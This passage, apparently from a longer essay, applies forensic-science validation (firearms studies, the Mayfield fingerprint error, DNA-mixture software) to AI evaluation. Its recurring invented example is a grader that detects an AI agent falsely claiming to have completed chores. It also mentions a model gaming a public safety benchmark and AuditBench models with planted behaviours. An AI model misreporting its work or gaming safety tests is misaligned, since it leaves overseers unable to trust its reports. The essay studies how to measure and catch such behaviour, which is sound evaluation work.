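Examiners who compare a whole set can also use their earlier answers to work out later ones. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military organisation, told PCAST that the task was like a sudoku puzzle, in which the first answers help with the rest. If cartridge cases A and B came from the same gun, C must match both of them or neither. The effect grows quickly with the size of the set. Ten cartridge cases form 45 pairs, which would allow about 35 trillion sets of answers if the pairs were independent, but only 115,975 of these are free of contradictions. Some researchers favoured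 such designs because a few objects yield many comparisons, but comparisons that constrain one another provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones.

Two other studies removed some or all of this help. In the Miami-Dade study, 165 examiners each tried to match 15 samples to a collection of known samples, but two of the 15 came from a gun not represented in the collection. An examiner who always chose the closest match would have got those two wrong. The design was only partly open, because the other 13 samples had matches and the examiners still worked through a whole set.

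The Defense Forensic Science Center wanted a better study and helped pay for one that was fully open. The Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab with no ties to law enforcement, gave 218 examiners 15 problems each. Each problem consisted of one cartridge case and three others test-fired from a single gun, which might or might not have fired the first. The study used 25 guns, all new 9mm Ruger pistols. The gun had fired the first case in five of each examiner's 15 problems, but the examiners did not know this proportion. PCAST would have preferred it to vary between examiners, presumably so that they could not work it out and use it.

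PCAST compared the false positives in these studies, leaving out inconclusive answers:

| Design | False positives | Conclusive answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set (four studies) | 2 | 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 |
| Partly open set (Miami-Dade) | 4 | 192 | 1 in 48 |
| Separate problems, open (Ames) | 22 | 1,443 | 1 in 66 |

The rate was about 106 times as high in the Miami-Dade study as in the closed-set studies, and about 78 times as high in the Ames study. We cannot attribute the whole difference to the design, because the studies used different guns and examiners, and four errors are too few for a precise rate. The rows also count different things. In the two lower rows, every answer concerns a sample whose gun was absent. The closed-set studies had no such samples, so their 10,205 right answers are all correct matches. A clean measurement would require giving both kinds of test to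 the same examiners. Still, the difference is very large and in the predicted direction. The examiners were also more cautious in the open designs, and in the Ames study they declined to give a decision on about a third of the problems in which the gun was absent.

Some practitioners defended the older designs. A national committee on firearms standards argued that sorting a set resembles casework, because examiners often begin by sorting the ammunition from a crime scene. PCAST replied that studies should test the ability examiners testify about, which is identifying the particular gun that fired a bullet, rather than sorting. Stephen Bunch, who had run some of the earliest firearms studies, agreed that answers within a set depend on one another, but thought researchers could still learn something by estimating how many of the comparisons were independent. When he did this for his own 2003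 study of eight FBI examiners, he concluded that the false positive rate could be as high as 4.3%. The corresponding figure for the Ames study is 2.2%.

### Easy non-matches

An open set can also be too easy. In 2016 the Justice Department asked PCAST to consider a new study in which 31 examiners sorted ammunition from eight pistols of four different makes. Most of the comparisons were between pistols of different makes, so examiners could often rule out a match from the guns' class characteristics alone. Telling apart two guns of the same model is harder and matters most in court. The researchers did not report the two kinds of comparison separately, so nobody could work out how often examiners failed at the harder one.

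Suppose a test contains 900 easy non-matches, on which examiners make no mistakes, and 100 hard ones, on which they make five. The false positive rate is 0.5% overall but 5% on the hard non-matches. The researchers could make the overall rate as low as they liked by adding more easy non-matches.

By the same reasoning, a test of the grader in the invented example needs truthful reports that look suspicious. For example, an agent might fail to save a file twice, succeed the third time and then report that it saved the file. If all the truthful reports come from chores that went smoothly, the grader may be detecting trouble during the chore rather than false reports.

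### How AI tests can give answers away

A multiple-choice question is a closed set, since one of the options is normally right. (This parallel and those that follow are inferences, because the firearms researchers were not writing about AI.) A model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. If it can also rule out two wrong options whenever it guesses, perhaps because they are vaguer than the right one, it will average 80%. The extra 20 points do not reflect knowledge of the subject, and a user who asks the model an ordinary question will not supply four options.

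Testers can check for this by deleting the questions and showing the model only the options. A score well above 25% means that the options contain clues to the answer or that the model has seen the items before. Testers can also make the set open by removing the right answer from some items and adding "none of these" to all of them. These checks add work. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reliance on highly constrained tasks to the need to test at scale.

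A grader can also face a closed set. If testers show it two transcripts and ask which one contains a false report, it only has to pick the more suspicious one. Its score does not measure how often it would flag an honest agent's report as false when reading one transcript alone. If it reads all 1,200 transcripts in a single session, it may estimate how many contain false reports and adjust its verdicts to match. Testers can avoid both problems by presenting each transcript in a separate session.

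An AI model's training data may also include the test itself, an advantage the firearms examiners lacked. Schwartz and colleagues warn that this contamination inflates scores. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers check for it, track how long their items remain valid and build test sets that resist leakage.

Testers can estimate the effect of contamination by writing new items of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 85% on the published items and 70% on the new ones. The 15-point gap could come from contamination, or the new items could be harder. An older model, trained before the published items came out, can help separate the two explanations. If it scores 50% on the published items and 48% on the new ones, difficulty accounts for about two points of the gap and contamination for about 13. The estimate is rough because items that are hard for one model may not be hard for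 the other.

In safety tests, contamination can make a model look safer than it is. A model trained to refuse every request in a public benchmark might still comply with similar requests that are worded differently. Many benchmarks are open to this problem, since 170 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed test for predefined risks using predefined triggers.

Contamination also makes it harder to borrow the good forensic practice of sharing test data. PCAST pointed to a Boston University collection of 25,000 profiles from known DNA mixtures, which independent groups can use to test software. If AI testers published 25,000 transcripts with the answers, developers could easily end up training their next models on them, deliberately or not. Testers may have to publish only their method and a sample of the items, which will make their results harder for outsiders to check.

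The content of a test set can be one-sided too. A closed-set firearms test has no sample for which "none of these guns" is the right answer. The AuditBench models were one-sided in the same way, because all of them had a planted behaviour. A model that refuses everything will get a perfect score on a safety test that contains only harmful requests, and so will a model that refuses nothing if the requests are all harmless. A useful set includes both kinds of request in closely matched pairs. For example, a parent might ask how much of a cleaning product is dangerous to a child, and someone else might ask how to hide the product in food.

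Test items may also be cleaner than those in real use. In 1984 researchers measured 397 bite marks that volunteers had carefully made in wax, and concluded that human teeth are unique beyond reasonable doubt. But criminal cases involve bites on skin, and PCAST describes later experiments on living pigs and human cadavers in which skin distorted the marks in every direction. In a 2010 study with known biters, the same teeth failed to leave consistent marks. DNA analysts face a milder version of the problem. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that their proficiency tests consist mainly of DNA from one person or simple mixtures from two, in generous amounts, whereas real samples often contain traces from several people.

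Schwartz and colleagues similarly complain that most AI benchmarks judge single questions and answers, although users hold long conversations and act on what they are told. In the invented example, the testers make a task impossible by deleting a file. Real users also give vague instructions, change their minds halfway and ask for things that are only partly possible. To find out whether this difference affects the grader's error rate, the testers could take a random sample of real transcripts, ask people with access to the files to establish which reports were false, and compare the grader's error rates on the real and artificial transcripts.

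### When one average rate misleads

Testers who include a realistic variety of items must also decide how to report the results, because a single average may hide that variety. In 2024, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* reported an unusually varied firearms study by Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, who worked for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Noblis, a research organisation. Forty-nine practising examiners made 3,156 bullet comparisons. The bullets ranged from intact to fragmented and came from several makes of gun and two main types of ammunition.

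The results depended on almost everything that the researchers varied:

- **Gun:** Bullets from Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels have a different style of rifling, led to far more inconclusive or "unsuitable" answers than bullets from conventional barrels. Results also differed among the conventional guns.
- **Ammunition:** Almost all the mistaken exclusions came from pairs in which one gun had fired two types of bullet, a hollow-point and one with a full metal jacket.
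- **Damage:** The more damaged a bullet was, the more often examiners called the comparison inconclusive.
- **Type of non-match:** Examiners excluded bullets of different calibres almost every time. All the mistaken identifications involved bullets of the same calibre with the same number and width of grooves.
- **Examiner:** Accuracy varied widely, and a few people made many of the errors.

NIST and Noblis then convened 17 specialists, most of them firearms examiners, to consider what the results meant for casework. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) cautions strongly against quoting an overall rate from the study, because it would average over an arbitrary mix of conditions. Examiners would probably have got many more answers right if the study had used only one model of Ruger pistol than if it had used only Glock 17s with the same ammunition.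 Either result would be correct, but it would not apply to guns in general.

This advice is in tension with PCAST's. In 2016 PCAST wanted any firearms expert who testified to report the rates from the Ames study, an estimated 1 in 66 and possibly as high as 1 in 46. By the working group's reasoning, those figures apply to cartridge cases from new Ruger pistols of one calibre, and perhaps not to a damaged bullet from an old Glock. The examiners' argument is sound, and they do not object to courts hearing a rate. They ask anyone who cites one to name the guns, the ammunition and the extent of damage, to explain which answers were left out of the calculation, and to add that examiners differ.

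A study large enough to estimate an average well may be too small to estimate rates under specific conditions. The working group acknowledges that the study could show that guns differed but could not precisely measure the rate for any one combination of gun and ammunition. Suppose researchers divide 3,156 comparisons among ten combinations of gun and ammunition, three levels of damage, and matching and non-matching pairs, giving 60 groups of about 53 comparisons each. If the true error rate were 1 in 66, most of the groups of non-matching pairs would probably contain one error or none. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance the few conditions that matter most and collect enough cases of each.

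The hypothetical grader shows how an average can mislead in an AI test. Suppose the testers divide their 1,200 transcripts into those of short chores, with up to 20 steps, and those of longer ones. For now, an undecided transcript counts as not flagged.

| Chores | Truthful reports wrongly flagged | False reports correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Long | 8 of 200 (4%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
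| All | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

A customer who reads only the bottom row will expect the grader to flag 1.2% of truthful reports. But suppose that 80% of the customer's truthful reports come from long chores. The rate to expect is then

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 3.3%

This is nearly three times the advertised rate, although the grader has not changed and the testers made no mistake. Customers can work out the right average for their own mix of chores only if the testers publish the rate for each kind of chore, not just the bottom row.

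The same problem affects tests of the models themselves. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often different situations occur in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

### The limits of DNA-mixture software

Forensic scientists have tried to state the range of conditions in which a method works, and the best-developed example is the analysis of DNA mixtures. When several people have touched a steering wheel, their DNA profiles overlap, and an analyst may not be able to tell which genetic variants came from the same person, or even how many people contributed. Since about the 2010s, laboratories have increasingly interpreted mixtures with software that calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results would be if the suspect's DNA were in the mixture than if it were not.

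PCAST accepted some of these programs, but only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the total amount exceeded the program's minimum. It set these limits because it had found little published evidence beyond them, and it did not claim that the software failed there. The validation papers on four-person mixtures covered 7 and 17 distinct mixtures for one leading program, TrueAllele, and 2 and 3 for another, STRmix. Geneticists typically use hundreds of samples to validate an important medical test. Some of the studies also made many mixtures from the DNA of only a few people, or even a single group. PCAST thought this inadequate because a mixture's difficulty depends on how much the contributors' profiles overlap. AI testers should be similarly wary of a benchmark with thousands of items generated from a few templates.

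In a New York murder case outside the tested range, the two programs disagreed about whether a sample contained a trace, about 1%, of the defendant's DNA. The judge excluded the evidence, and the defendant was later acquitted. When PCAST met the developers, John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that different kinds of mixtures needed testing. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele argued that they did not, because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to implicate an innocent person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but a program also makes assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, and those may be wrong. An AI developer who argues that a model must be safe because of how it was trained is making the same kind of argument, and that claim also needs to be tested.

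In a later NIST review, Butler and colleagues set out to assess how reliable the interpretation of DNA mixtures is, but concluded that they could not do so in general for the software's likelihood ratios. These ratios have no true value to compare them with, because they depend partly on the analyst's assumptions. Researchers can still use samples with known contributors to check whether a ratio supports the correct conclusion, but the answer depends on how many people contributed, how much DNA each left, how degraded it is and how many variants they share. Anyone relying on a result therefore has to judge its reliability for that case, using validation data from known samples of similar complexity. The data that laboratories have made public are not detailed enough for an outsider to do this.

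Differences among programs support this caution. Butler and colleagues cite a comparison in which two programs analysed the same three-person mixture and produced likelihood ratios that differed by a factor of about a trillion. Both ratios were enormous and supported the same conclusion, so the difference might not have mattered to a jury. In a larger comparison of 428 mixtures, the programs differed most when a mixture had more contributors or one contributor had left very little DNA, and in those cases the differences could change how an expert would describe the strength of the evidence.

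PCAST's limit is easier for a judge to apply, but NIST's approach is more accurate, because even a three-person mixture within the limit can be difficult if the contributors are related. An AI tester can do both by stating a simple outer limit and publishing the results for each condition inside it. However, DNA scientists understand the chemistry well enough to list most of the factors that make a mixture difficult, while AI testers have much less theory for working out which conditions matter.

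### A statement of limits for an AI test

Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed state their omissions or weaknesses. They suggest, for example, that the designers of a test of attacks on a model's safeguards should say so if they did not try manipulation over several messages.

The forensic examples suggest what a fuller statement might look like, though the list below is an inference. For the company that tested its agent on 200 office chores, it could read as follows:

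| Condition | What the test covered | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The March release, with the company's standard instructions | Later releases and customers' own instructions |
| Tools | Files, spreadsheets and a calendar | Email, web browsing and payments |
| Effort | One attempt at each chore, with no pressure on the agent | Repeated attempts, insistent users and extra training |
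| Language | English | All other languages |
| Task length | Up to 40 steps | Longer tasks |

An agent given a new tool can make new kinds of false claims. An agent that cannot send email is unlikely to claim that it has sent one, so a test without an email tool provides no evidence about such claims. Test results also depend on the testers' tools. In the AuditBench experiments, the investigating agent succeeded much more often with the best additional tool than through conversation alone. A report that investigators found nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists the tools they had.

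Effort matters most when a tester claims that a model cannot do something. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure. A tester who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made, how long they spent improving their instructions, whether they gave the model extra training and how much computing power they used. They should also compare this with the effort that a determined user could make. Firearms examination has no real equivalent, because a model's answers can change with each attempt or new wording, while the marks on a bullet stay the same.

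Schwartz and colleagues report that critics have faulted AI benchmarks for focusing narrowly on English. A grader could behave differently in another language even if the agent did not. Testers could check this by translating a set of transcripts, keeping the same known answers, and comparing the grader's results in the two languages.

Success rates can fall quickly as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will complete about 90% of ten-step tasks without an error, but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real agents correct some of their errors, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why evaluators should not extend a result from short tasks to long ones without a test.

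The conditions can also interact. A grader that handles long English transcripts and short French ones may still fail on long French ones. Testers cannot try every combination, so they should at least test the ones they expect to be both common and difficult.

### When a new model needs a new validation

A firearms examiner who receives a new gun test-fires it instead of reusing cartridge cases from the last one. Similarly, the company has to run the chores again before making its claim about a new version of the agent. The old result is evidence about a different model, though it can help the testers decide where to look.

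If a model could carry out a dangerous task, its more capable successor probably can too, unless the developers have done something to prevent it, so the old result is a reasonable starting assumption. A finding that the older model could not do the task does not carry over, because the successor may well be able to.

Whether the grader also needs a new validation depends on what has changed. If the company replaces the AI model that does the grading, or rewrites its instructions, it has in effect hired a new examiner. The working group warns against assuming that a study's rates apply to any particular examiner, and the same caution seems right here. The testers can give the new grader the same 1,200 transcripts, provided that it has not trained on them. Even a software update that seems minor deserves this check, since software can contain mistakes that no one notices in ordinary use. Butler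 and colleagues mention a comparison of DNA programs that uncovered a coding error in one of them.

If only the agent has changed, the grader will be reading a new kind of transcript, much as a firearms examiner might receive an unfamiliar combination of gun and ammunition. A smaller check may be enough at first, such as collecting 100 new false reports and counting how many the grader catches. If its sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 60%, it will catch about 60 instead of 75. Chance usually shifts such a count by only four or five, so the testers will probably notice the drop.

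A rise in the false positive rate is harder to detect. If it has risen from 1.2% to 4%, the testers should expect four wrong flags among 100 truthful reports instead of about one. But about 43% of the time they will see three or fewer, which could easily happen at the old rate. A dependable check would require several hundred truthful reports. If either rate has clearly worsened, or if the new agent works with tools, languages or task lengths outside the original statement of limits, the grader needs a full validation on the new material.

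These rules help only if the testers know when the model has changed. Schwartz and colleagues list unstable model versioning among the obstacles to reproducing AI research, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. Testers can record the exact model version and date for each test, and regularly rerun a small set of unpublished tasks. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the model has changed.

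## Keeping the answer from those who judge

A test with realistic items and clearly stated limits can still go wrong if the people who judge the items expect a particular answer. Irrelevant information about a case can sway a judgment toward the answer it suggests, which is called contextual bias. Concern about it grew after FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack in Madrid to a lawyer in Oregon.

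### How the FBI matched the wrong man

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched for it in a database of millions of prints. The computer returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner compared them with the print from the bag and concluded that it belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

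On April 13 the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, and a court-appointed expert also matched the print to him. The Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the court released Mayfield after two weeks in jail.

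The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the department's own agencies, found that the two men's prints were unusually alike, with ten of the points where ridges end or split in much the same arrangement. The database search made such a coincidence more likely, because searching millions of prints for the closest match also turns up very similar prints from other people. Daoud's print was not in the database.

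After finding ten similar points, the examiners reasoned backward. They used Mayfield's clear print as a guide to the murky one from the bag, and saw details in the murky print that were not there. They relied on tiny features such as pores, none of which turned out to correspond to Daoud's print. The upper left part of the print from the bag did not fit Mayfield, so they explained it as a separate touch, possibly by another person. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but the Inspector General concluded that the match needed too many of them.

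The examiners' knowledge about Mayfield himself seems to have influenced them only after they made the match. They did not know at first that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, but they had learned both by the time the Spanish objected. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. The Inspector General thought that this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

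Reviewers disagreed about the second check. The verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and some members of an expert panel convened by the FBI called the check "tainted". The Inspector General found no compelling evidence for this, since the court's expert had no FBI colleagues to contradict and still made the same mistake. That is a good reason to doubt that loyalty caused the error, but expecting a match could still have misled both examiners. The court had asked its expert to review an FBI identification, so the expert also knew the FBI's answer.

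### Experiments on examiners

The Mayfield case also provided the misleading story for an experiment. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience and found, for each, a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. About five years later, a colleague showed each expert their pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had agreed to be tested covertly at some point but did not know that this was the test. They were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one still called it a match.

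Five people are too few to show how often context changes a decision. The experiment also had no control group that re-examined prints without the story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. An FBI study that PCAST describes gives a rough idea of how likely that is. When 75 examiners saw some of their earlier pairs again after about seven months, 85 to 90% of their conclusive answers stayed the same. If each of the five experts had a 15% chance of changing an answer anyway, four or more would do so in fewer than one in 400 such experiments. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, unless the five experts' prints were much harder than the FBI's.

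The story was unusually strong, however, and it pushed the experts away from a match rather than towards a false one. In a small 2009 pilot that PCAST reviewed, examiners who received biasing information made no false matches in 69 conclusive comparisons, while the control group made one in 43. These numbers are too small to show that the information helped, but they are a reason not to assume that context always produces false matches.

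Examiners cannot do without the suspect's print, but it is a source of bias. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The examiners first marked features in the crime-scene print alone. The software then showed them the known print and recorded every change they made to their marks. In 90.3% of identifications, examiners added or deleted features in the crime-scene print after seeing the known print. Even when an identification rested on eight or fewer shared features, the examiner had usually added some of them during the comparison.

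Many of these changes may be harmless. Examiners spend more time on a print when they compare it, and a true match can draw their attention to real details they had missed. But a false match can lead them to see details that do not exist. In the study's only false identification, the examiner had added almost all the shared features after seeing the known print. One case does not show that revisions cause errors, especially since examiners also made revisions in nearly all the correct identifications.

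Another paper by the same FBI team, which PCAST quotes, suggests how some revisions arise. For most examiners, the number of features marked jumped at about seven, but for those who followed a 12-point standard, it jumped at 12. The FBI scientists took this as evidence that examiners' conclusions influence their marks, perhaps because some decide early and then mark enough features to support the decision.

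### Recording first, releasing information in stages and checking blind

After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before they compare it with anyone's. The FBI adopted this rule, and PCAST wanted every laboratory to do so. Examiners may still add features later, but they must record them separately. The rule does not prevent bias. Ulery and colleagues used software that enforced this order, and one examiner still made a false identification. But anyone reviewing that examiner's record could see that almost all the evidence for the match was added after the comparison began.

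Requiring examiners to record features may also change their decisions. When examiners in the study judged a crime-scene print good enough only to exclude people, then compared it with a print from the same finger, they made an identification 26% of the time. The figure was 1.8% in earlier research that did not require examiners to mark features. An error rate measured without such records may therefore not apply to a laboratory that requires them.

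The next step is to control what else examiners learn, and when. They never need to know that a suspect has confessed, and some of the information they do need can wait. In Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist who testifies in court on forensic evidence, recommends a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A firearms examiner would first record the class characteristics of the cartridge case from the crime scene, then check whether the test-fired case shares them, and compare the fine marks only if it does. Some European laboratories work this way, but the practice has not become common in the United States. The procedure requires someone other than the examiner to hold the case file and decide what is relevant.

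Finally, a second examiner can check the result without knowing what the first one concluded. But if the laboratory sends only identifications for checking, the second examiner can infer the conclusion from the request. FBI researchers therefore proposed sending verifiers cases with a mix of conclusions. In its review of the Mayfield case, the Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI planned blind checks with decoy non-matches. Ten years later, PCAST knew of no blind verification programme that used a suitable mix. Many laboratories consider it too expensive to re-examine exclusions.

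### What happened in Rhode Island

Errors at Rhode Island's state crime laboratory show that a check may be of little use when the checkers know the first answer. In 2024 the Rhode Island Office of the Attorney General announced that a state commission had recommended suspending the laboratory's firearms comparisons. Ronald Nichols, an outside consultant, re-examined 15 cases. His *Report of Findings RISCL* (2024) states that in one of them all three of the laboratory's firearms examiners made misidentifications.

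According to Scurich, the cartridge casings in that case differed in their class characteristics, which should have ended the comparison at once. One had marks with rounded corners and the other had square ones. The examiners instead focused on a few fine marks that lined up. Those who checked the match knew that a colleague had already declared it. One examiner looked at the same items twice and missed the difference both times.

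Nichols found both confirmation bias and a lack of diligence, according to Rhode Island PBS's *What Will It Take to Exonerate the Rhode Island State Crime Lab?*. All three examiners left, and nearly two dozen criminal cases stalled while laboratories in other states repeated the tests. We cannot tell how much of the failure came from expectation and how much from carelessness, because nobody had equally careless checkers examine the same cartridge cases without knowing the first answer.

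Scurich also mentions a prominent firearms examiner who testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Fingerprint examiners change 10 to 15% of their own conclusive answers when they see the same prints again. Firearms examiners may be more consistent, but 50 years without a disagreement suggests that the second examiners were not judging independently.

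### Would objective methods solve the problem?

PCAST considered it more important to make fingerprint comparison objective than to improve it as a subjective method. One could therefore object that elaborate precautions against bias distract from that work, since a program that measures two prints does not need to be shielded from a suspect's confession.

This objection is right about fully automatic methods, but those were not ready for courts when PCAST wrote, and Scurich says the newer statistical methods for firearms are not ready either. In the meantime, a rule that looks objective may still depend on biased observations. For example, some countries, including Spain, required 12 matching points for a fingerprint identification, but the FBI examiners believed they had found at least 15 in Mayfield's case. The Inspector General therefore concluded that a numerical standard would not necessarily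 have prevented the error.

In AI evaluations, it makes sense to first automate whatever a program can check, then keep the answer from whoever judges the rest. In the invented transcript example, a program that looks for a missing file is better than any reader, however carefully the answer is kept from them. But a checklist with a pass mark of eight out of ten is no more objective than the grader's judgment on each item.

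### Protecting graders from the expected answer

Applying the forensic remedies to AI evaluation is an inference, but they fit the transcript example well. The log of the agent's actions is like the unclear print from the crime scene, and the agent's closing report is like the suspect's clear one. A grader who has just read "I updated all five spreadsheets" may find five updates in an ambiguous log. Testers can show the grader the log alone, ask for a list of the steps the agent completed, and save the list before revealing the report. If the grader later adds a step, testers record the addition and the reason for it separately.

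This requires software that locks the first list if the grader is human, and two separate requests if the grader is an AI. A model that receives the log and the report together can see the report while it makes the list, even if it is told to ignore the report. Dror and colleagues gave their experts a similar instruction, and four of the five still changed their decisions.

Graders also do not need to know which company made the agent, how its previous version scored or how many flags it can receive and still pass. Testers can remove this information, but an AI grader may still respond to the style of text from its own model family.

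A second grader should receive a mix of transcripts that the first grader flagged and transcripts that it cleared. In the example, the first grader flagged 162 transcripts and cleared 808. If the second grader receives only the 162, it can confirm or overturn those flags but will never find a false report that the first grader missed. Testers could add 162 of the cleared transcripts, chosen at random, and hide the first grader's verdicts and explanations. On average, the added transcripts would contain four of the 20 false reports that the first grader wrongly cleared.

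AI graders are easier to blind than people in one respect, because a new session contains no memory of the earlier verdict if testers have turned off stored history. Testers can therefore repeat the experiment by Dror and colleagues at large scale with a control group. They could have the AI grade all 1,200 transcripts twice without a note, then a third time with a false note saying that an expert found the report truthful. If 3% of verdicts change between the first two runs and 9% change when the note is added, the note accounts for about six percentage points.

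### Measured biases in AI graders

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, measured how AI graders score replies from their own model family. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 3,000 replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. A model from each company then graded all the replies for psychological safety on a scale from 0 to 5. The Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave replies from its own family an average of 4.14, while the other two graders gave the same replies an average of 3.16. The difference is 0.99 before rounding, and they call it a self-preference premium. The OpenAI and Anthropic graders each scored replies from their own family about 0.12 lower than the other graders did.

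These figures mix favouritism with general leniency. Gemini was the most lenient grader overall, and the published averages imply that it scored the other companies' replies about 0.56 higher than the other graders did, so only about 0.4 of the 0.99 is specific to its own family. The same correction makes Anthropic's Claude look less impartial, because it scored the other companies' replies about 0.9 lower than the other graders did, but its own family's only 0.12 lower. Neither difference proves favouritism, because graders have less room to disagree about replies that deserve nearly full marks. A fair test would compare replies of equal quality from different families.

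Disagreement with a human expert was larger. On a sample of 173 replies, Gemini's scores for handling a crisis averaged 1.89 points higher than a psychologist's. Gemini flagged 9.7% of the relevant replies as failures in handling a crisis, while Claude flagged 30.8%. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge that their single psychologist, who helped to design the grading scheme, is a reference point rather than the truth. They also offer their own grading model as the alternative. But the gap between Gemini's and Claude's failure rates does not depend on the psychologist, and it means the choice of grader could decide whether a product passes.

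There is less evidence on whether graders yield to a stated expectation. In Lavinda's small chemistry pilot, the remark about a teaching assistant's doubts helped ChatGPT, but the remark was true of all five altered copies. It was false only for the correct version, where ChatGPT kept its correct calculation. One case is not enough to show whether the model would give in to a false claim.

Lavinda also cites a much larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, who inserted one invented detail into each of a set of clinical cases and collected 5,400 responses from six models. With ordinary instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 83% of responses. An instruction designed to prevent this reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. These results are a good reason to keep unverified claims about a transcript away from the grader, although accepting a false detail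 is not the same as adopting someone else's verdict.

### Staff who know which result the company needs

Suppose the company's agent needs two flags or fewer to pass, and the grader raises three. Employees who are waiting to release the product reread the three flagged transcripts, decide that one is ambiguous and remove its flag, so the agent passes. They may be sincere, and even right about that transcript, but they did not reread the other 197, where the grader may have missed a false report. If they had checked those too, the total might have stayed at three or risen. Financial independence would reduce the temptation, but an independent tester who rechecks only the unwelcome results will also get a biased total.

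Fingerprint researchers have faced a similar choice about whether to exclude apparent clerical errors. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 4.2%. The researchers noted that 35 of these appeared to be clerical errors, though they could not be certain. Without those 35, the rate falls to 0.7%. PCAST reported both figures but held that researchers should not exclude errors after seeing the results. Clerical errors happen in casework too, and they can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which nobody is likely to investigate.

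PCAST requires researchers to set their analysis in advance, and this rule is easy to apply to AI graders. Before anyone sees a result, the testers can write down what counts as a false report, what happens to ambiguous transcripts, who settles disputes and how many flags the agent can receive. Whoever settles disputes should get a mix of flagged and cleared transcripts and should not see the running total.

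Sometimes the results show that a rule is faulty. For instance, the grader may have flagged every agent that wrote "saved" when the software had saved the file automatically. The testers can then correct the rule, apply it to all 200 transcripts, publish the scores under both the old and new rules, and try the new rule on fresh transcripts. If only the corrected score passes, readers can judge whether the change was justified.

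### Why a second check does not multiply the error rates

The Justice Department argued to PCAST that when a second examiner checks the first, their error rates should be multiplied. By this reasoning, if each makes a false identification once in 24 times, both will do so only once in 576. PCAST replied that this holds only if the examiners' errors are unrelated. Some prints are harder than others, and a print that misleads one examiner is more likely to mislead the next.

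The Mayfield case shows how wrong the result can be when error rates are multiplied as if examiners erred independently. Three FBI examiners and the court's expert all made the same false identification. At the lower of the two rates that PCAST reported, one in 604, the chance of four independent errors would be about one in 133 billion. But these errors were linked, both because the prints were similar enough to make the comparison difficult and because the later examiners knew the earlier answer. A blind check keeps later examiners from knowing the earlier answer, but it doesn't make the prints any easier to tell apart.

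A blind check would probably still help. Of the six false identifications in the FBI's 2011 study, five involved pairs that a large majority of examiners correctly excluded. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none of them. Examiners seem more likely to repeat missed matches. When FBI researchers gave examiners the same pairs again, the examiners repeated about 30% of their false exclusions, although the overall false exclusion rate in the original study was only about 7.5%. Because the same people judged twice, the 30% figure may reflect personal habits as well as difficult prints. PCAST concluded that only experiments could establish how much a blind check reduces the error rate.

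The arithmetic is simple if two graders have the same chance of error on any given case and do not influence each other:

chance that both are wrong = p² + V

Here p is the average chance of error, and V is the variance of that chance across cases, a measure of how unevenly the errors are spread. The grader in the transcript example wrongly flagged 12 of 1,000 truthful reports, so p is 1.2%. A second grader of the same quality could help a great deal or rather little:

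| Where the false flags occur | Chance that both graders flag a truthful report |
|---|---|
| Equally likely on every transcript | 0.014% |
| 4% of long chores and 0.5% of short ones | 0.034% |
| 60% of 20 confusing transcripts, and no others | 0.72% |

In the last row, the second grader removes only 40% of the false flags, whereas multiplication would predict that it removes almost 99%.

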